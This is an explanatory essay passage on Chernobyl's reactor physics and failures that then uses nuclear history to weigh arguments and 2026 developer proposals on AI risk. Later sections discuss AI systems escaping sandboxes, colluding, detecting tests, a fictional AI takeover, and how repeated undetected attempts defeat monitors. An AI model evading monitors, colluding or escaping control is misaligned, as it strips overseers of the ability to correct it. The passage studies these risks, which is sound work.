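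The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by at most 2β as the water thinned out, then fall below its starting value, so a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. Measurements contradicted this from 1973 on. At Leningrad Unit 1, the first reactor of the type, the steam effect climbed from −0.2β to +5.1β as the number of fixed absorbers fell from 211 to 32. Two reactors at Chernobyl gave almost the same result. A switch to slightly more enriched fuel in 1976 did not fix the problem, and nobody revised the safety analysis to match the measurements.

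Fuel absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter, and in normal running at high power this outweighed the effect of the steam and hid it. Below about 20% of full power, or 640 megawatts of heat, the total feedback became positive, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Before the accident, nobody had measured or calculated the steam effect below half power.

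### Rods that could add reactivity

The reactor had 211 control rods. Most had a graphite section about 4.5 meters long hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was up, the graphite displaced water in the channel, which made the rod more effective. Because the core was 7 meters tall, a fully withdrawn rod left 1.25 meters of water in the channel above the graphite and another 1.25 meters below it.

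When such a rod started down, its absorber entered the top of the core and lowered reactivity there. Its graphite pushed water out of the bottom, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, reactivity rose there. At 0.4 meters a second, the graphite took about three seconds to displace the lower column of water, while the absorber took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Whether a scram initially raised or lowered reactivity depended on where the power was concentrated in the core and how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators tracked the inserted rods as a reserve, counted as the equivalent number of rods still in the core. In calculations made after the accident, a scram cut reactivity strongly with a reserve of 30 rods, removed less than β in the first six seconds with 15, and added reactivity for the first eight seconds with 7. The operating rules said to shut the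 reactor down at once if the reserve fell to 15, but once it had fallen to 7, following that rule was dangerous.

An early design draft from 1965 did not have this fault. Its absorbers were 7 meters long and covered the whole core, and 68 of the rods were reserved for emergencies. In the final design, most absorbers were 5 meters long, and the first plants had 21 emergency rods.

### The night of 25 to 26 April

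The accident happened during a safety test. If a plant lost outside power, its diesel generators needed more than 60 seconds to reach full speed, as the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016) explains. Engineers hoped that a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could drive the cooling pumps in the meantime. A test in 1982 had failed, and they had repeated it with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. They planned the 1986 test for about 30% of full power, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They regarded it as an electrical test, so nuclear safety staff gave it little attention.

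| Time | Heat output (megawatts) | Reserve (equivalent rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 1:06 a.m. | 3,200, starting to fall | 31 |
| 7:10 a.m. | 1,500 | 13 |
| 3:20 p.m. | about half of full power | 17 |
| 11:10 p.m. | about half of full power | 26 |
| 26 April, 1:22 a.m. | 200 | 6 to 8 |

On the first morning, xenon built up after the cut in power, as it had at Hanford, and the reserve fell as the operators withdrew rods to compensate. At 2 p.m. they isolated the emergency cooling system for the test. The Kiev grid controller then asked them to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by nine hours. During the delay, the reserve almost recovered as the xenon adjusted to the lower power.

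During the second reduction, at 12:28 a.m., power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30 while an operator was switching between automatic control systems. Xenon built up again, and the crew pulled out more and more rods but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts. This was far below the planned level, but they decided to run the test there.

They also switched on two extra pumps, so all eight were running. The strong flow left little steam in the core. Because power was so low, little cool water was returning from the turbines, and the water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power could therefore produce a great deal of steam.

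Xenon was densest in the middle of the core, which left separate peaks of power at the top and bottom. The two halves behaved almost like independent reactors. Depending on conditions, a section of the core between 0.7 and 2 meters tall could be critical by itself. Nearly every rod was now high enough that inserting it would push water out of the lowest 1.25 meters.

At 1:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine. Over the next 35 seconds, four pumps slowed and the flow through the core fell by 10 to 15%. At 1:23:40 somebody pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising fast enough to set off alarms. At 1:23:49 an instrument registered high pressure in the space around the core, a sign of burst fuel channels. The operating log for 1:24 records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped partway down.

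That space could withstand the steam from two burst channels out of the reactor's 1,660. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which tore the remaining channels and jammed the rods. The core lost its water, which produced the full steam effect.

### What Soviet specialists already knew

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad Unit 1 destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. According to the 1991 report of a Soviet inquiry chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which the IAEA reprints, a commission that reviewed the design in 1976 recognized that the reactor's own characteristics had caused the accident. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the design, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody built one before 1986. The staff at Chernobyl never learned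 what had really happened at Leningrad.

Physicists saw the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also saw it in the start-up tests of Chernobyl Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote to warn the design institute that if power fell by half, the reserve would shrink, the power would become uneven from top to bottom, and a scram might then add reactivity. It added that closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely.

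In February 1984 the design institute told all the RBMK plants that it intended to allow at most 150 control rods to be fully withdrawn and to require the other 61 to be at least half a meter into the core. This limit never reached the operating instructions, and it was weak. Sixty-one rods inserted half a meter into a 7-meter core are equivalent to only about four fully inserted rods, well under the existing minimum of 15. The designers had recognized the effect but had not worked out how large it could become. The IAEA found that people widely believed that the conditions that would make it serious would never occur.

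The operators knew much less. Their instructions described the reserve as a means of keeping the power evenly distributed, and they had not been told that the shutdown system depended on it. They also could not easily check the reserve, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. No alarm sounded when the reserve was too low.

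The regulator was in a poor position to insist on changes because, until 1984, it belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the reactors. Shteynberg's commission found that the design broke Soviet safety rules in force when the authorities approved it, including one requiring designers to prove a reactor safe if its total feedback could become positive.

### The reports of 1986 and 1992

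Four months after the accident, a Soviet delegation led by Valery Legasov explained it to foreign experts in Vienna. In its report, the delegation heavily blamed the reactor staff, according to *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (Physics Today, 1986). The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account in their first report, written within a week of the meeting. They described the positive steam effect and criticized the design for relying so heavily on its operators, but they had not heard about the rods. Representatives of the Western nuclear industry, who were trying to reassure the public about their own plants, also stressed human error, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

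| Question | First report, 1986 | Revised report, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | Operator's mistake | Cause unknown, possibly faulty equipment |
| Isolating emergency cooling | Violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to the accident |
| Disabling the scram that follows loss of both turbines | That scram would have saved the reactor | Procedures required disabling it at low power, and the scram might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
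| Low reserve of rods | The operators had a clear warning from the computer | They broke the limit but probably did not know the figure |

The last row matters most for judging the crew. The computer stored the reactor's condition about a minute before the accident, but nobody calculated the reserve from those data until afterwards, when it was done at another plant.

Western analysts began to suspect the rods when they tried to reproduce the surge. With power concentrated at the top and bottom of the core, the steam effect was too weak to match the published record, so they looked for something else that could have added reactivity. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987. But V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, had described it to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, on 1 May 1986, five days after the accident, and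 to the country's leaders on 9 May. In June a scientific council chaired by Aleksandrov attributed the accident entirely to the plant's staff.

The revised report still criticizes the operators for leaving the rods where even well-designed ones would have acted too slowly, and for changing the test on the spot instead of stopping when they could not reach the planned power. That criticism is fair because the operators could see that the reactor was in an unusual state, even if they had no way of knowing that its shutdown system had become a hazard.

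### Disputes about the last seconds

Nobody has established why the operator pressed the button. According to the 1986 account, he was reacting to a rise in power. Shteynberg's commission found no such rise in the records and nothing else that required action, which suggests he may simply have been ending the test.

Analysts also disagree about whether the rods alone could have caused the surge. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible causes, including sabotage, a broken pipe and failing pumps, with the recorded data and found that only the rods fitted. But when three Soviet groups simulated the rods going in, their models showed power rising to about 3.5, 9 and 80 times its starting value. None of the models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed.

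The results were extremely sensitive to the starting conditions. In one study, changes of up to 20% in the initial power distribution determined whether total power after 6.5 seconds was 31 or 64 times its starting value, and whether 5 or 40 fuel assemblies reached the point of breaking up. The institute that had designed the reactor produced the lowest of the three estimates. It concluded that something else must have contributed, perhaps steam entering the core from the pumps, but had published no proof of this by 1991.

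Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, rejected the claim that the high flow made water boil at the very bottom of the core. He had a strong interest in how the accident was explained, because a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that such pump conditions were common and that the instructions covered them, though he accepted that two or three pumps had exceeded their flow limits.

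The IAEA considers the rods a probable and decisive factor but does not consider the matter settled. It also questions whether the answer matters, because a pump failure or a burst channel could have set off much the same accident. The answer does not matter for preventing another accident, because the designers had to correct both the steam effect and the rods regardless of which had contributed more.

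### Changes to the other reactors

The Soviet authorities were able to announce the main changes less than six weeks after the accident because specialists had proposed many of them years before.

| | In April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added if all the coolant turns to steam | 4 to 5 times β | about β |
| Normal reserve of rods | 26 to 30 | 43 to 48 |
| Reserve at which operators must shut down | 15 | 30 |
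| Time to insert the ordinary rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast rods | none | 24, fully in within 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts |

Engineers reduced the steam effect by putting 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core and requiring operators to keep more control rods inserted. Plants needed more highly enriched fuel to make up for the extra absorption. New control rods had longer absorbers and no water column beneath the graphite. The control room displayed the reserve, and bypassing the emergency system required two keys.

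Steam still raises reactivity in the modified reactors. Losing all the water would add about β, enough to reach prompt critical, but the fast rods remove more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds. The IAEA warned that plants could lose part of the improvement if they used the richer fuel to keep each load in the reactor longer, because plutonium would build up and strengthen the effect of steam again.

### How far missing theory explains the accident

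Supporters of the understanding-first position can point to gaps in the theory. The designers' calculations gave the wrong result for a core without water, and programs that could track the power in three dimensions became available only shortly before the accident. Nobody had calculated the combined effect of the steam, the xenon and the rods at 200 megawatts.

Existing knowledge was enough to prevent the accident. Measurements had shown the steam effect by the mid-1970s, and the letter of December 1983 described the danger in the control rods closely enough to justify changing them. Banning operators from withdrawing so many rods would also have required no new physics. But the knowledge stayed with a few institutes that could not impose changes themselves or rely on a regulator to do so. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers' warnings about a stuck valve never reached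 the plants.

Chernobyl also counts against the engineering position, which relies on people correcting the errors they find. People had found this error and left it in place for 28 months. The reactor's protections were not independent either. The same rods controlled the power, limited the steam effect and shut the reactor down, so the crew weakened all three functions by pulling the rods out to overcome the xenon.

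Like the spare fuel tubes at Hanford, the reserve of rods was a safety margin, but it worked only if the operators maintained it, and they did not know what it was for. The Hanford tubes would have helped even if nobody remembered why DuPont had installed them. A Kurchatov specialist quoted by Shteynberg's commission said that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced Soviet engineers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

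### What a containment could have held

The Chernobyl reactor largely lacked containment. Strong rooms enclosed most of the cooling pipes and directed any escaping steam into pools of water, but no pressure-resistant building of the kind common in the West covered the top of the reactor. The space around the core could withstand only two burst channels.

In August 1986, the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that IAEA analysts thought a steel and concrete housing would have greatly reduced the release. But in 1991 Shteynberg's commission wrote that nobody had done serious research on the question.

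A containment building at Chernobyl might have failed in the first moments of the accident. Three Mile Island's containment survived a hydrogen burn, but at Chernobyl the fuel shattered in the cooling water, and the explosion threw pieces of the core out of the building. In its first report, the IAEA warned that a fast power surge can threaten every barrier at once, and concluded that designers must prevent such surges instead of counting on a building to contain them.

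The case for a containment is stronger for the days that followed. Air entered the wrecked core, the graphite burned, and large releases of radioactive material continued until after 5 May. A building that cracked but stayed standing would have limited the air supply and trapped some of that material. It could have done little for the men already inside the plant. Two workers died that night and 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The public might have benefited more, because radioactive iodine from the plant gave some people high doses to the thyroid. The association cites a United Nations committee's figure of some 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal.

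## How the nuclear record is used in the argument over AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Chicago pile as their example of success and Chernobyl as their example of failure. Their account of Chicago, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with what the pile lacked, such as a metal vessel, a containment building, inspectors and a thick rule book. They write that a reader who did not know the ending would expect a disaster. There was none, because Fermi already knew he was dealing with an exponential process and knew where to stop.

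Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine the same pile built by people who do not know why the bricks grow warm. Inspectors and certified bricklayers would not save them, because nobody would know what to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares call such measures "safety theater", and they think AI developers are in much the same position as these builders, who have no Fermi. In an imagined dialogue, one speaker sees no reason to worry while scientists cannot agree on where the dangerous threshold lies. The other answers that the disagreement is a reason to worry, because it shows that nobody understands the bricks yet.

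The book uses Chernobyl in a chapter on alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. In Kraus's summary, a self-amplifying reaction can develop faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Both could be true of a superhuman AI. The chapter also compares alignment to space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch, and to computer security, which has to hold against an intelligent attacker that, in this case, might be the AI itself.

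Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi could have met a surprise like the one at Castle Bravo. They imagine an unknown effect that appears as power rises and lifts k from 1.0006 to 1.02. The formula used earlier for BORAX-I shows what that would have meant in Chicago. Power would have grown by a factor of e every

0.0014 / (0.02 − 0.0065) = 0.10 seconds

The safety rods needed about two seconds to go in. If nothing else had slowed the rise, the power would have increased from half a watt to more than 100 megawatts in that time. The claim that the emergency equipment could not have stopped the increase in time is correct.

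### What kept the Chicago pile safe

Fermi's group stopped the first run at about half a watt. Effects of this kind appeared in later reactors, but at thousands of times that power or more. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that the low power avoided many complications. Starting at low power guards against what one does not understand, so even by their account the pile's safety did not come from understanding alone.

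The contrast between understanding and safety theater leaves out most of what the group did, including the nightly neutron counts, the cadmium strips and the automatic rods, which were neither theory nor paperwork.

Defenders of the book can answer that the counts and the cadmium were useful only to people who knew the law of the chain reaction. That is true, but it makes the claim more modest, because a theory then only has to tell people what to measure and what will stop the process. Fermi's easily met that standard. No early nuclear project, including Fermi's, had a theory good enough to rule out surprises like lithium-7.

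AI developers meet part of this lower standard. They do not have an agreed quantity to watch, but they can stop a model by switching off the computers it runs on. This works whatever the model has learned, as long as no copy is running somewhere else.

The Chernobyl argument is weaker than the Chicago one. Every power reactor runs close to prompt critical, yet most have run for decades without a runaway, largely because their designers gave them negative feedback. The Chernobyl reactor lacked it at low power, and specialists already knew of its faults. A fast, self-amplifying technology with narrow margins can therefore be managed, although it is unforgiving. The comparison still has some force, because reactor designers knew how to make the feedback negative, and nobody has shown how to do the same for an AI system that helps improve its successors.

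### Replies to the nuclear comparison

Few critics of the book have answered the nuclear comparison directly. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for a video about the book, lists six critiques of the book and its authors. Two of the six titles refer to the comparison with evolution, and none mentions reactors.

Kraus is an exception, objecting that historical analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but they reply that nuclear weapons cannot copy or improve themselves and are not smarter than humanity. Kraus calls this just another analogy and counters that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while today's AI developed from mostly harmless chat assistants.

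That reply is weak, because harmless piles also preceded the first reactor. Fermi's earlier piles were all too small to sustain a reaction, so their safety was no evidence that a larger one would be safe. Kraus makes a better point when he says that AI developers can pause training, check its progress, try clever tests and make changes. Fermi's crews did much the same as they stacked graphite. This approach works for AI only if the checks would reveal the danger in time.

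### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

The leading developers mostly defend the engineering position without mentioning reactors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer.

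Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice.

Anthropic also acted on its own, postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model, and was not a response to a particular incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic measures its oversight of AI agents, which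 are models that carry out tasks on the company's computers. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk staff.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes them. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To meet the second, a developer would have to produce something like a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

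Other developers have written safety frameworks. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities they would find intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help novices make biological weapons. Nuclear regulators specify design-basis accidents in a similar way, and both approaches have the weakness of covering only dangers somebody has thought of.

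These proposals accept much of the understanding-first position. Amodei wants developers to be able to look inside their models. Altman and Brockman go further. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The developers differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly in thinking that they can gain enough understanding while they build.

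### Perplexity and k

Fermi's crews could stop in time because the threshold is k = 1 and neutron counts showed k approaching it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that might help AI developers set their own limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

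Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for solving problems, writing code and behaving as an assistant should. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over N tokens of text it has not seen before,

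log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

This is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several values. The last column converts them into the probability the model typically gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
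|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the yardstick. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Downes, who writes a newsletter on learning technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a first proposal, but developers cannot be held to a limit that has no number.

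Comparing log-perplexity with k, which OpenAI did not do, helps show what the proposal lacks. The law of the chain reaction guarantees that a pile's behavior changes at k = 1, whatever the pile is made of, but no known law singles out a value of log-perplexity in this way. Nothing in the step from 40% to 47% suggests that major mathematical results should appear at 47%. Yudkowsky made this point when OpenAI published its figures, commenting that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

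### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss does not register what models gain from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

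| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. This is a serious problem because a safety limit requires one.

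The other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond to a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from the same exchange, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

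Perplexity is therefore more like the amount of uranium in a vessel than like k. The same amount can be harmless in a narrow pipe and critical in a wide tank, just as models with nearly the same loss scored from 127 to 149. Fuel-processing plants could still use mass limits effectively because physicists had measured the most dangerous shapes and set the limits accordingly. Nobody knows how capable reinforcement learning could make a model with a given loss.

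The amount of computation used in training, which some rules rely on, looks no better as a gauge. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

### A trend that bent the wrong way

A number without a threshold can still give warning if it changes predictably, but OpenAI's pretraining loss did not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

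A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would reach the middle of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities. That drop of 0.07 would take about three years and two months at the old rate and a little over five months at the new rate.

Early extrapolations from Fermi's readings were also poor, but nearly all erred on the safe side. A forecast based on OpenAI's figures up to 2025 would have been wrong in the dangerous direction. Fermi's crews measured progress by the number of layers in the pile, which they controlled, whereas the OpenAI trend is plotted against time. Loss could still be predictable from a model's size, data and training method even if nobody foresaw how quickly those would improve.

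Part of the bend may be an artifact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits it has little test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not account for that. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the acceleration. He is probably right, since a tokenization change in 2024 could hardly cause a bend in 2026.

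### AI research done by AI

A closer counterpart of k might describe how far AI improves itself. Suppose each improvement in AI lets it do research that leads to another improvement r times as large. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − r) times the first one, as neutrons do in a pile below critical. The total is twice the first improvement if r is 0.5 and ten times if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last until something else limits the process, such as a shortage of computer chips. The developers don't make this comparison either, but Kaplan says they must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

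Kaplan wants developers to track how much AI speeds up AI research, along with the capabilities of finished models and their ability to evade monitoring. Anthropic already measures how much of its research AI performs. That share is useful but differs from r, because AI could do 90% of the work while r stays well below 1 if progress depends mainly on the remaining 10% or on the supply of chips.

The existing measurements are also hard for outsiders to use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal evidence, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of it was open to more than one interpretation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant capabilities are also getting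 harder to measure, whereas in Chicago the warning became clearer with every layer.

One of Anthropic's measures works a little like delayed neutrons. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. If a new generation takes six months, 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it, so the wait has a larger proportional effect as development speeds up.

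Delayed neutrons no longer slow a reactor beyond prompt critical. Similarly, a wait would do little to slow AI research if older models, which face no wait, could keep it going on their own. It also would not slow a competitor that does not wait.

### Failures small enough to learn from

The engineering position assumes that a technology's early failures will be survivable. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. A safeguard failed, the company noticed, and it stopped to deal with the problem, which is how failures are supposed to be handled under the engineering position.

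Yudkowsky and Soares reply that failures of this kind come from systems too weak to kill everyone. Kraus quotes them as saying that an AI that developers can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus answers that they have not shown why the two kinds of system should be sharply different, and suspects they are thinking of how far human intelligence surpassed that of chimpanzees.

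Only some of the problems in the nuclear record gave warning. Hanford's xenon and EBR-I's bending rods appeared as oddities that people could study. In the SPERT tests, nothing in the well-behaved runs indicated that the next one would end in a steam explosion. Kraus is right that nobody has proved that AI will change this abruptly, but developers who rely on small steps need some reason to think that it won't.

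Events since Kraus wrote support him on another point. In the book's fictional story, an AI called Sable takes over the world. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's developers do no real safety testing even though it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when its training ends. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. No takeover has followed, and that same month Anthropic was delaying its next model and OpenAI was proposing limits. This is modest evidence, because proving a theorem is only one of Sable's abilities and the proof is only weeks old.

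In the reactor cases, physicists could also put some upper bound on how bad an accident could be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a runaway reaction in Chicago could not have destroyed the human species. There is no agreed upper bound on the harm superhuman AI could do.

The wartime physicists faced one question on which they could not learn from failure, because nobody would have survived it. Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. The physicists could not test this on a small scale, so they calculated it, deliberately overestimating how readily nitrogen fuses and how much energy it releases. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that even under these assumptions, hot air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion could supply it. They added that no bomb could heat enough air to come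 near that worst case.

The atmospheric ignition calculation is the best nuclear precedent for the understanding-first position, because the physicists did not rely on gradual testing when a single failure would have been final. It also shows that the theory did not have to be complete. They did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew enough to choose a value that was certainly too high. AI developers would need a comparable way to overestimate what a model can do, and Kaplan's argument about loss shows that pretraining does not give them one.

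### Layers that the system can test

A flood can defeat several of a reactor's safeguards at once without searching for weaknesses in them. An AI system that pursued its own goals might search for them, which is why the book draws a comparison with computer security.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions. If such actions happen by accident, one in 100 gets through. But if a system can keep trying different actions without anyone reacting, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding a second independent monitor of the same quality raises the number of attempts needed for the same chance to about 10,000, which is a small number for a computer.

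The response to a blocked attempt therefore matters more than the number of monitors. If the developers shut the system down the first time a monitor catches it, the system gets only one try, with a 1% chance of success against one monitor. This works only if the system cannot practice undetected and people take the alarm seriously. At Three Mile Island, operators ignored a hot pipe because it had been hot for some time.

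Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously review the memories, messages and outputs of more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI systems might collude and leave humans out. Monitors can fail together even without colluding, because models trained on similar text by similar methods are likely to miss the same problems. A different kind of safeguard, such as limits on what the system can access or a requirement that a person approve certain actions, would add more protection than another model of the same kind.

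Kaplan's proposal to test whether models can evade monitors addresses this problem. It would check whether a layer holds against the system it is supposed to contain, which nuclear engineers never had to do because uranium doesn't try to evade safeguards. The result would again be a lower bound on the model's ability to evade, since a model that fails in a test might succeed later with more attempts or a stronger reason to try.

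### From weak systems to strong ones

Soares makes a more general argument against learning from today's models. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the host Spencer Greenberg suggests that developers gained a good deal of control over their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5, and asks whether this should give people hope. Soares answers that two theories predict the same improvement. One is that developers are learning to make AI care about the right things, and the other is that AI cares about strange things that happen to coincide with the right ones during training. Because good behavior in training fits both theories, he does not consider it evidence for either.

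Soares illustrates this with evolution. An observer of early humans would have seen them eat well and raise children, and might have concluded that they cared about reproduction for its own sake. Humans' later use of birth control showed otherwise. Soares thinks the informative cases are the ones where the two theories predict different behavior. He cites chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, even though the same models could explain, when asked, that this was wrong.

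Soares's logic is sound, but small-scale tests can still be useful. Fermi's test columns would have stayed far below critical whether or not a larger pile could sustain a reaction, but he could tell whether it would from a small difference in how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. He knew from theory to look for that difference. Soares's example of the delusions suggests that AI researchers can find such differences too, though with less to guide them.

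Unlike Fermi's graphite pile, an AI system may also behave differently during a test. The references collected by 80,000 Hours include a news report that Anthropic's Claude 3 seemed to detect when it was being tested. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, good test results may not predict how it will behave afterward.

Some researchers are trying to develop the missing theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. It breaks the change down into the training pressures that cause it, and the researchers checked it on several models and training setups. They write that qualitative arguments dominate the discussion of such changes, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that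 AI has nothing like Fermi's theory. Developers could use such a framework to decide what to measure while they train a model. To forecast how a much stronger model will behave, they would also need to know that the same pressures will still shape it.
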